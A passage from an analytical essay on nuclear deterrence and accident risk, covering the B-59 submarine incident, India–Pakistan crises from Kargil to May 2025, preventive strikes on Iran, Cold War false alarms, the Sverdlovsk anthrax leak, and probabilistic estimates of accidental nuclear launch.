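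On the night of 27 October B-59 had to surface among American warships to recharge its batteries. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, fired past it and shone searchlights that blinded the captain, Valentin Savitsky. The National Security Archive (2022), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, has pieced together what happened next from the recollections of Soviet submariners. Savitsky thought war had begun. He called for an emergency dive and told his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down from the conning tower. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and not attacking. He called the captain back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. This account doesn't include the vote described in a popular version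 of the story, in which only Arkhipov, out of three officers, refuses to launch.

The archive's director said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," as quoted in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. This may overstate the evidence. Without Arkhipov, the torpedo officer might have questioned the order, the torpedo might have missed, or Kennedy might have held back after losing a ship, and nobody knows how likely any of these was.

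Fear of nuclear war made Kennedy and Khrushchev cautious, but Savitsky nearly fired because he feared an attack that he thought had already started. Schelling was right that wars come from decisions, but he was mainly thinking of governments that could wait for better information. Savitsky could see little and had no reliable contact with Moscow. The National Security Archive also records that, on the same day, enemy fire brought down one American spy plane over Cuba and another strayed over Siberia after its pilot got lost. McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later challenged the whole idea of crisis management, according to the CWIHP Bulletin (2024), a journal of Cold War history.

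### Waltz and Sagan on the spread of nuclear weapons

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued from 1981 onwards that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful. Governments often start wars because they wrongly expect to win with bearable losses. Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make this mistake much less likely, because even a leader who misjudges everything else can see that losing several cities would be a disaster. Deterrence also does not require equal arsenals. A few warheads are enough if the enemy cannot be sure of finding them, and a poor country can hide a few. Waltz applied the argument to Iran in a 2012 article, "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb".

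Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that states don't act like a single cautious person, because the military organisations that look after their weapons have habits and interests of their own. Officers are more likely than civilians to think that war is inevitable, and so to recommend a preventive attack. They may prefer prestigious weapons to well-hidden ones, and their routines can reveal where hidden weapons are. Sagan also expected accidents. He thought the risks would be worst in new nuclear states with weak civilian control over the army.

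Waltz answered that soldiers are often more cautious than civilians about starting wars, and that the stakes force nuclear organisations to be careful. The two men disagreed mainly about whether a sensible leader would be in charge, and less about what such a leader would do. Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved much as Waltz would expect, while the B-59 incident is closer to what worried Sagan. But the superpowers had rich, experienced military organisations, so India and Pakistan, which both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, were a better test of what happens when the weapons spread.

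### Kargil, 1999

In February 1999 the Indian and Pakistani prime ministers, Atal Bihari Vajpayee and Nawaz Sharif, met in Lahore and declared that they would work to prevent conflict. The Pakistani army had been preparing an operation in Kashmir since before the winter. That spring, its soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights near Kargil that overlook India's supply road to Ladakh. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur, 2005) describes an incursion 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front.

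*Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) describes the crisis from the viewpoint of a former Indian diplomat. Pakistan claimed that the intruders were Kashmiri militants, but Indian intelligence intercepted a telephone call in which Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, discussed the operation with his chief of general staff. India attacked uphill to retake the heights but forbade its aircraft to cross the Line of Control, even after losing two aircraft and a helicopter.

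On 30 May Pakistan's foreign secretary warned that his country would "not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal". Two days later a spokesman said the foreign secretary had not meant nuclear weapons. Bruce Riedel, who was on the staff of the US National Security Council, has written that American intelligence detected signs that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Both Musharraf and the Indian government denied moving any. In early July Sharif flew to Washington for help, but President Clinton told him to withdraw his troops. The fighting ended on 26 July, after more than a thousand people had died in battle.

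India's decision not to widen the war did much to contain it, as did American pressure on Pakistan. Civilian control failed in Pakistan, where the generals did not fully brief Sharif before the operation and overthrew him in October. Kapur, drawing on Sagan, also thinks the Pakistani army put a tactical gain ahead of strategy and overestimated what nuclear weapons could force India to concede.

### Whether the bomb caused Kargil or limited it

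Most scholars explained Kargil by the stability–instability paradox, the idea that starting a war is safer when a state is confident it will stay non-nuclear. Kapur objected that this logic fits a strong attacker, such as the Soviet Union in Europe, but Pakistan was weaker than India. Pakistan could match India near the border at first, but India had about twice as many active troops and combat aircraft. Kapur reports that India could have 25 divisions facing Pakistan's 21 within three weeks, and 28 after about six weeks. If nuclear war had been unlikely, India could have answered the incursion with a full-scale invasion and won.

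Kapur argues that Pakistan could attack only because a full-scale war might well turn nuclear. Its strategy required that a limited attack be unlikely to cause nuclear war immediately, but that a large Indian response be dangerous enough for India to avoid it. The danger also drew the attention of foreign governments, which Pakistan hoped to involve in the Kashmir dispute. The strategy resembles Powell's model, in which a weak but determined state exploits its opponent's fear of escalation.

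Kapur supports this with interviews. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister of Pakistan, told him that top army officers believed India "could not resort to conventional war" because Pakistan had nuclear deterrence. A senior official in Pakistan's foreign ministry said the weapons had made the country "more confident". Neither had planned Kargil, and the army also expected a local military advantage. Still, Kargil was the first war between India and Pakistan in 28 years, and it began within about a year of the nuclear tests.

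In *Nuclear Stability in South Asia*, Ganguly (2008) argues that India held back in the 1999 Kargil war because Pakistan had nuclear weapons, and that neither American intervention nor concern for India's image explains its restraint. The same Indian government had defied world opinion a year earlier by testing nuclear weapons. In *Toward Nuclear Stability*, he concludes that two recent crises would have become full-scale wars without nuclear weapons. A comparison with 1965 supports his view, because India responded to a Pakistani attack on Kashmir that year by widening the war. In 1999 it sent men uphill under artillery fire, often above 15,000 feet, when it could have attacked Pakistan on easier ground elsewhere.

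These positions are partly compatible. Kapur agrees that nuclear danger helped to restrain India, and fear of nuclear escalation could have both encouraged Pakistan to begin the war and discouraged India from expanding it. In their joint book, *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb*, Ganguly and Kapur still disagree about the overall effect. Ganguly argues that nuclear weapons have stopped disputes from growing into full-scale war, while Kapur argues that they have fuelled a cycle of provocation and response that could easily have got out of control.

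An invented example shows why it is hard to decide between them. Suppose that nuclear weapons prevented two conventional wars that would each have killed 20,000 people, but caused all six of the crises that Sood counts between 1999 and 2025, and that a nuclear war would kill 20 million. The expected deaths from the crises are lower than the 40,000 deaths prevented only if each crisis had less than about one chance in 3,000 of becoming a nuclear war. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. If some of the crises would have happened without nuclear weapons, the comparison becomes more favourable to Ganguly.

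### What India learned

Kargil persuaded some Indian leaders that India, like Pakistan, could fight a limited war without starting a nuclear one. V. P. Malik, who had commanded the Indian army during the war, told Kapur that "Kargil showed the way." The table, which relies mainly on Sood, lists India's actions in each crisis and the nuclear signals that accompanied them.

| Crisis | India's military response | Nuclear signals |
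|---|---|---|
| Kargil, 1999 | Attacks on its own side of the Line of Control | A veiled Pakistani threat, and disputed reports of weapons being readied |
| Attack on India's parliament, 2001–02 | Mobilised about 500,000 troops but did not attack | Missile tests and statements by both sides |
| Mumbai attacks, 2008 | None | Little or none |
| Uri attack, 2016 | Ground raids across the Line of Control | None |
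| Pulwama attack, 2019 | Air strike on Balakot, outside Kashmir | Pakistan announced a meeting of its nuclear command, and officials of both countries raised nuclear fears with Washington |
| Pahalgam attack, 2025 | Missile and drone strikes on airbases and other military sites | Pakistan announced a similar meeting, then denied it |

Indian leaders were still worried about nuclear use in 2002. Vajpayee's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said he had been fairly certain Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if Indian troops crossed the border, though "actual use is uncertain, perhaps doubtful". Even that possibility was enough to make him cautious.

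From 2016 onwards, India used more force against Pakistan in each crisis than in the last. In 2019 the danger may have come from each side's beliefs about the other. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote that it took a few hours to convince each government that its rival was not preparing for nuclear war. Sood suspects some exaggeration, but if Pompeo was even partly right, both governments were close to the situation of Schelling's householder and burglar, in which each might shoot because he fears the other is about to.

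### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) is a detailed early reconstruction of what followed. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, including two in cities in Pakistan's Punjab heartland. It avoided Pakistani military targets and described the strikes as "non-escalatory". Pakistan apparently shot down several Indian aircraft within hours, and at that point both governments could have claimed success and stopped.

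Pakistan sent waves of drones into India over several nights, and India hit Pakistani air-defence sites. The fighting peaked on the night of 9 May, when Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads and India struck at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase near Rawalpindi. The two armies agreed a ceasefire the following afternoon. Fewer than 200 people appear to have died.

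Both sides tried to limit the fighting. Neither appears to have sent manned aircraft into the other's airspace, and ground forces exchanged fire only in and around Kashmir. India's most senior military officer, General Anil Chauhan, said afterwards that there was "a lot of space before that nuclear threshold is crossed", as The Citizen's *The Nuclear Edge* reported. His Pakistani counterpart, General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, said "nothing happened this time" but would not rule out a miscalculation in another crisis, according to Daily Ausaf's *Strategic miscalculation cannot be ruled out at any time*.

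But actions that seemed measured to one side did not always seem so to the other. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack, so when India retaliated on 8 May, many Pakistanis saw fresh aggression against Lahore and Karachi. The Stimson Center concludes that by the last night neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". On 9 May American officials, who had been keeping their distance, received intelligence that alarmed them and that they have not made public. Vice President J. D. Vance called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and American phone calls through the night helped to bring about the ceasefire. During that night's diplomacy, the Pakistani military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Three hours later the defence minister said no meeting had been scheduled.

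*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons during this fighting. The Stimson Center's account does not support this. The Center found minimal evidence for a rumoured strike on a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian Air Force denied making one. The Nur Khan base is in the same military district as the headquarters of Pakistan's nuclear planners, but more than a kilometre from their offices. Still, Pakistani commanders may not have known what India was aiming at, and Indian media reported intercepted messages in which they worried about attacks on their command systems.

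The May 2025 conflict gives some support to both Ganguly and Kapur. India and Pakistan stopped far short of full-scale war, but they fought more extensively than in any crisis since Kargil. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* describes a conflict that nuclear weapons still constrained but no longer confined geographically. According to War on the Rocks, Indian leaders now believe that they can fight a conventional war below the nuclear threshold. They may be right, but Pakistan has an interest in keeping that threshold uncertain.

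### Attacking before a rival has the bomb

All these rivals already had nuclear weapons. When a state is still acquiring them, its enemies may decide to attack before it can use them to retaliate.

Let *a* be the chance that a rival will get the weapon if left alone, and *b* the chance that it will still get it after an attack. Let *L* be the expected loss if it does, and *C* the cost of attacking. A government that cares only about these quantities attacks when

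(*a* − *b*)*L* > *C*.

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 15. An attack that reduces the chance from 40% to 20% is worth 20, which exceeds *C*, so it is worthwhile, but one that reduces it only to 30% is worth 10 and is not. A deadlier weapon increases *L*, but it increases *C* only once the rival has it. Greater destructive power can therefore make an attack more likely before the rival acquires the weapon and less likely afterwards. Waltz would reply that governments overestimate *L*, because a new nuclear state is as easy to deter as an old one.

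Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Iraq responded by expanding a secret weapons programme, so the 1981 attack may have done little to reduce the long-term risk.

Iran is the largest example. On 12 June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, found that Iran was not complying with its nuclear obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a twelve-day war. In late February 2026 Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again. Both governments maintained throughout that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon. G7 leaders endorsed that position in June 2025, and NATO's secretary general repeated it in March 2026.

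Endorsing the aim does not show that Iran was about to build a bomb. The agency's finding was evidence that Iran had broken its commitments to inspectors, but it did not alone establish that Iran was making a weapon. Iran denied wanting one and cited its membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a religious ruling by its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Neither was a permanent guarantee, since a state can leave the treaty and a new ruling can replace an old one. In a 2014 book, the journalist Gareth Porter argued that the evidence of an Iranian weapons programme was fabricated, but the book predates these wars and cannot settle what Iran was doing in 2025 or 2026. Another common objection, that Israel has nuclear weapons itself, is a complaint about double standards and could be fair whatever Iran intended.

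Some supporters of the slogan feared that Iran might pass nuclear material to terrorists, or that its government might fall and leave weapons in the hands of extremists. Their view did not depend on Iran's leaders being impossible to deter. Waltz's argument applies less to those cases.

The 2026 war shows that the 2025 attack had not ended the fear of an Iranian bomb for long, but the attackers gave other reasons for the war too, so that fear alone may not have been enough to cause it. Other governments may notice that nobody has attacked North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could already devastate Seoul with ordinary artillery, but it still gives a threatened state a reason to build a bomb quickly and secretly.

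### The nuclear taboo

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and fear of retaliation may not be the only reason. In 1999 the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that a "nuclear taboo" had developed during the Cold War, with help from anti-nuclear movements and governments without nuclear weapons. She later defined it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. Her best evidence comes from wars like Vietnam, in which the United States did not use nuclear weapons even though its direct opponent had none.

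If the taboo against using nuclear weapons is strong, leaders should reject their use without seriously weighing its advantages. Joshua Schwartz, a critic of the idea, argued in 2024 that American and other policymakers have seriously considered nuclear use on several occasions. Janina Dill, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that majorities would support nuclear use when it was the most effective option, though support fell when many civilians would die. There has also been no really hard test of the taboo, such as whether a nuclear-armed state would let an invader destroy it rather than use its nuclear weapons.

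The taboo also fits some of the crises badly. Savitsky apparently called for his nuclear torpedo as soon as he thought he was at war. Mishra worried about crossing the border because he thought Pakistan might break the taboo. If every government were completely confident that the taboo would hold, Pakistan's nuclear weapons could not deter an Indian invasion. The taboo plausibly explains why nuclear states have not used nuclear weapons against opponents that lack them, but it does not explain India's restraint well. The threat of retaliation could still deter states after one nuclear use, whereas a single use that gave the attacker a clear advantage might do lasting damage to the taboo.

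### Arsenals without a treaty

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states had about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025. Russia and the United States had around 90% of them. China had about 600, India 180 and Pakistan 170. Sood reports that China's arsenal is expected to roughly treble within a decade.

New START, the last treaty limiting the Russian and American strategic arsenals, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired in February 2026. Kimball, who campaigns for arms control, writes that the Trump administration has since failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. All three countries are modernising their forces, and he expects deployed strategic arsenals to grow.

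McNamara thought 400 delivered weapons would be enough to destroy much of the Soviet Union. Today's warheads are generally smaller, but Russia and the United States each deploy about four times that number. Adding more would do little to make retaliation more frightening, but it could make the other side's weapons more vulnerable. Without treaty inspections, each government also has to rely more on its own estimates of the other's arsenal. New limits are harder to agree on with three large nuclear powers. If each of two states insists on having as many warheads as its two rivals combined, both can be satisfied only if the third has none. Governments often want such parity, even though a secure second strike does not require it.

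In South Asia the danger comes more from speed and doctrine than from the number of weapons. Pakistan has developed the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a 70-kilometre range, to deter even limited Indian attacks. After the fighting in 2025, Modi said that India would treat terrorism as an act of war and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". ThePrint's *Why compressed nuclear decision times should worry both India and Pakistan* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Pakistani corps commander said nuclear reaction times between the two countries had shrunk from minutes to seconds. He may have been exaggerating, but neighbours have less warning than Moscow and Washington do. A head of government could now receive the kind of warning that a submarine captain misread in 1962 and have very little time to check it.

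### How far to trust these histories

Participants in a crisis have reasons to shape accounts of it. The commanders of the Soviet submarines left the events on B-59 out of their draft report to Moscow and tried to keep them secret for almost forty years. When Arkhipov finally spoke in public, he wanted to defend the navy's reputation and did not mention his own part. The men who described Savitsky's order had not witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. Arkhipov also said that the crews learned how close war had been only after returning home, which is hard to reconcile with Savitsky believing that war had already started.

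Even honest participants may not know why their government held back. After the Mumbai attacks in 2008, India did not retaliate with force. Sood asked people who were in Delhi at the time and heard two explanations. Some thought Pakistan's readiness to use nuclear weapons first had deterred India, and others thought India could not hit the militants accurately enough. The decision is evidence for nuclear deterrence only if the first explanation is right. Interviews about Kargil have the same weakness, since they took place years later with participants who had careers and reputations to protect.

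Historians can also study only the crises that ended well enough for somebody to study them. They have no evidence of near misses that nobody recorded, or of any that governments still keep secret. The story of the submarine B-59 changed the accepted account of the Cuban crisis four decades later, and the National Security Archive expects more details when Russia declassifies its documents on the submarine operation.

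## Accidents and false alarms

Warning systems have to run and weapons have to be maintained every day, even when there is no crisis, and deterrence cannot prevent a computer fault or a missing air filter. If Schelling was right that accidents lead to war only through somebody's decision, it matters how close a false alarm came to reaching someone who could order a launch, and what could still have stopped the launch.

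### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. It describes the usual account, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, as a distortion. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

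Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that the test data was on the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack. NORAD could identify the error because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. Its officers later told a senator that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false.

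A well-known story makes the danger sound greater. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told by telephone at 3 a.m. that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling Carter when he heard in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places this in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, when NORAD had another false alarm. June seems more likely, because the apparent cause of that alarm was a 46-cent chip that put twos in place of zeros in messages about the number of missiles launched, which could easily produce 2,200. The Archive gives 1,400 for the November alarm. On either date, Brzezinski was close to waking the president, who would still have had to decide whether to launch, but with only three to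 seven minutes to do so.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, he reasoned that a real attack would be massive, and Soviet ground radars showed nothing. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as missile launches. Chatham House, a London research institute, considers this period one of the low points of the Cold War. Petrov made a good decision, but it may not have prevented a nuclear war, because at least three higher headquarters would have assessed the alarm before anybody could act on it.

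On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a large rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. American and Norwegian scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of a submarine-launched Trident missile. Russian officers feared that such a missile might open an attack by exploding at high altitude and blinding their radars. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews. Within minutes they could see that the rocket posed no threat.

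The day after the alarm, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told the press that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA officer, called this "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rates the danger at three out of ten. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he doubted that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and found it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. Officials had motives to do so, because the war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak and the officers who ran the warning system were resisting a takeover by the missile forces.

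Podvig also said that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian territory before launching. If that is right, and was also true in 1983, both Russian alarms were several steps from a launch. American forces have had the option of launching sooner, so there may have been fewer safeguards against a launch during the NORAD alarms than during the more famous Petrov incident.

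### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

A dangerous weapon can also kill people when no enemy, real or imagined, is involved. In April 1979, residents of the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) relied on gravestones, pathologists' notes, interviews and a list used to compensate the families of the dead.

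Meselson and colleagues worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. About nine in ten of those they could locate had been in a narrow strip four kilometres long, running south from a military microbiology site called Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown in that direction for most of 2 April and rarely for the rest of the month. They concluded that spores had escaped from the compound that day. They documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, and estimated that the release weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

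Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) report in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* that the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax leak happened after somebody removed a clogged exhaust filter and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours without one. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) also trace the leak to routine maintenance in *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, and they found no sign of genetic engineering in the strain. The death toll may have been higher than 66, since witnesses spoke of about 105.

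The Soviet Union kept anthrax for use against its rivals, in breach of a treaty it had signed, and accidentally killed its own citizens with it. The threat of retaliation could not have prevented the accident, which happened because a filter had not been put back. The accident was fairly mild for its kind because anthrax does not normally spread from person to person. Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported laboratory leaks since 1901, of which 56 infected people in the wider community and 29 killed at least one person. They attribute the 1977 influenza outbreak, which spread around the world, to the accidental release of a virus preserved since about 1950.

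### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning their parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning one step follows another so quickly that there is little time to intervene. In such systems, small failures will occasionally combine into a large one. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are frequent.

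High-reliability theorists are more optimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, and found far fewer serious accidents than the hazards would suggest. They credited leaders who put safety first, backup systems, constant training, junior staff with the authority to stop an operation, and a habit of learning from small mistakes.

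The two theories conflict most directly over backup systems. Suppose three checks each miss one false alarm in ten. If they fail independently, only one false alarm in a thousand gets past all three. But if something also disables all three together in one case out of a hundred, about eleven in a thousand get through. Perrow also thought that backups could cause accidents, because they add parts to the system and hide faults.

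Sagan, Waltz's opponent on the spread of nuclear weapons, applied both theories to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). One of his cases was the crash of a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The air force kept a bomber circling there so that its crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed the radar or only its communications had failed. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion. If it had, the radar might have gone silent, nearby detectors would have reported a nuclear blast, and the bomber's crew would not have answered. This would have looked just like the start of a Soviet attack, so an aircraft meant to prevent false alarms could have caused a very convincing one. The crash also complicates Schelling's case for keeping armed bombers in the air, since he treated crashes and accidental war as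 largely separate problems.

The NORAD false alarms partly support each theory. After the November 1979 alarm, the command's head reported "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, but in June 1980 an unrelated fault caused another. Sagan saw a flawed design behind both, and thought officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless technician. But NORAD had learned something, because it launched no fighters in June and then got its separate test computer. Staff also handled an ambiguous real launch in March 1980, of a Soviet missile from the Kuril Islands whose possible path included Alaska and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980), Brzezinski's military assistant, reported that they resolved it in five minutes.

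If Perrow is right, the danger grows faster than the arsenal, because the number of possible interactions between components does. Ten components can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. High-reliability theory predicts that the danger will change little as long as money, training and experienced staff grow with the arsenal, which may not happen in a hurried build-up or a poor country.

There is a fairly strong case that very fast alert is dangerous, whether Perrow or the high-reliability theorists are right. Perrow would say that faster alert tightens the coupling between parts of the system. High-reliability theorists could answer that constant alert keeps crews in practice, but their own account relies on people having time to question what they see, and a leader with only a few minutes loses much of that protection.

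Both theories are hard to refute, because a believer in normal accidents can say that the accident has not happened yet, and a high-reliability theorist can say that any organisation that has one was not highly reliable.

### Readiness against safety

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when its leaders order their use and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because many measures that serve one aim harm the other. A code lock can stop a rogue officer from launching, but it can also stop a loyal one if the code does not reach him after an attack. Letting local commanders launch on their own authority avoids that failure but raises the risk of a launch that leaders did not order, as the case of the submarine B-59 showed.

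The same conflict affects how much evidence a government demands. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) defines two policies for launching before enemy missiles land. *Launch on warning* requires evidence from either satellites or radar, while *launch under attack* requires both. Waiting for both rules out more false alarms but takes longer, and a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast may leave almost no time. After a false report of such a missile off Oregon in October 1979, Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes" (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022).

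Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to resolve a false alarm follows an exponential distribution. If staff take *y* minutes on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

e^(−*w*/*y*).

Suppose that false alarms take two minutes to resolve on average. With ten minutes to decide, 0.7% of them are still unresolved at the deadline. Halving the time to five minutes raises that to 8%, about twelve times as many.

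A secure second strike eases the dilemma, because its owner need not hurry. But an attack may destroy the leaders and their communications even if the weapons survive. During the late 1970s, American planners made launch under attack an established option. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought this weakened the earlier safeguard of confirming that an attack was real. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that would let a few officers in a bunker launch the missiles if contact with the leadership had been lost and nuclear bombs were exploding. That gave leaders less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, but it left the final decision to a few people relying on automatic signals.

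Some measures improve safety without weakening deterrence much. In Barrett and colleagues' model, if one country credibly kept its missile submarines far from the other's coast, the risk of a launch caused by a false alarm would fall by nearly half. If both did so, it would fall by two thirds. Podvig has suggested that each country secretly take its forces off alert part of the time, so that an attacker could never know when to strike. Secrecy matters because a visible return to alert during a crisis could look like preparation for an attack. If both countries kept their forces off alert half the time, the modelled risk would roughly halve.

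### Numerical estimates

Barrett and colleagues used a *fault tree*, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. The model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of alternative routes to the disaster. An ordinary false alarm causes a launch only if it looks serious enough to reach the president and the president then decides to fire. The model includes American and Russian errors, in calm periods and in crises.

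Barrett and colleagues estimated the yearly probability of a mistaken launch by running a model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Some inputs were historical. From 1977 to 1983, American warning staff held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches. They also held more serious threat assessment conferences, two a year in three of those years and none in the other four. Other inputs were judgements, such as a most likely rate of one US–Russian crisis every fifty years. The average yearly probability was 2%, the median was 0.9%, and the 90% range was 0.02% to 7%. If leaders would never believe a false alarm in calm times, the median falls to 0.3%.

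The model's weakest step is its estimate for events that have never happened. If something has occurred in none of *n* past cases, the model first assumes that every probability is equally likely, then updates on the record. This gives an average probability of 1/(*n* + 2), or about 8% after ten cases and 1% after a hundred. Very few false alarms, if any, have reached a president, so the model assigns a substantial chance to a launch largely because there is so little evidence against it. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to particular figures. If the risk had been a constant 7% a year, the chance of avoiding a mistaken launch from 1975 to 2012 would have been only 6%, so the top of the range looks too high. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 46%.

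In 2008 the cryptographer Martin Hellman made a simpler estimate of the annual risk that a crisis like the Cuban one would end in full-scale nuclear war. He assumed one such crisis every fifty years, a 10% to 50% chance that each would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and a 10% to 50% chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Other routes to war would add to this. The crisis rate has some basis in history, but the two probabilities are guesses, and they account for the whole width of the range.

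*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting political events. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045, whether by accident or intentionally. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The table converts these to constant yearly rates.

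| Estimate | Event | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war after a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | Median 0.9%, average 2% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least ten million deaths from nuclear weapons | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | The same | About 0.05% |

The fault tree's estimate of the risk from false alarms alone is higher than the experts' estimate of the risk from all causes combined. The experts probably think that leaders would hesitate more than the model assumes. The possibility that a mistaken launch would kill fewer than ten million people is unlikely to explain the gap. The median respondent in the survey also said that an accidental nuclear detonation would not change their forecast, which suggests that many of the experts share Schelling's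 view of accidents. However, the median expert thought that the overall risk would fall by 20% if every nuclear-armed state reviewed its own forces for the risk of accidental use.

Surveys cover every route to disaster, but nobody can check whether respondents are good at predicting something that has never happened. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, observes that estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. The figures in the table span a narrower range, though the highest is still a hundred times the lowest.

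### How to read a near miss

When a system raises a false alarm and then catches it, the episode can be taken as evidence either that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, warned Carter in 1980 to expect more false alarms, but was certain that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irreversible.

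The rule that Barrett and colleagues use for events that have never happened shows how far these readings cancel out. Suppose that a country has had *n* serious false alarms in *T* years and that none led to a launch. The expected number of launches per year is the rate of alarms multiplied by the estimated chance that one leads to a launch:

(*n*/*T*) × 1/(*n* + 2).

When *n* is large, this is close to 1/*T*. Over forty years, ten alarms give a risk of 2.1% a year and a hundred give 2.5%. If historians discovered ninety more alarms in the archives, the estimate would change little, because each discovery makes alarms look more common and safeguards look more effective. We therefore learn little about the risk by counting near misses. It is more useful to know what stopped each one, and whether the same thing would work in a crisis.

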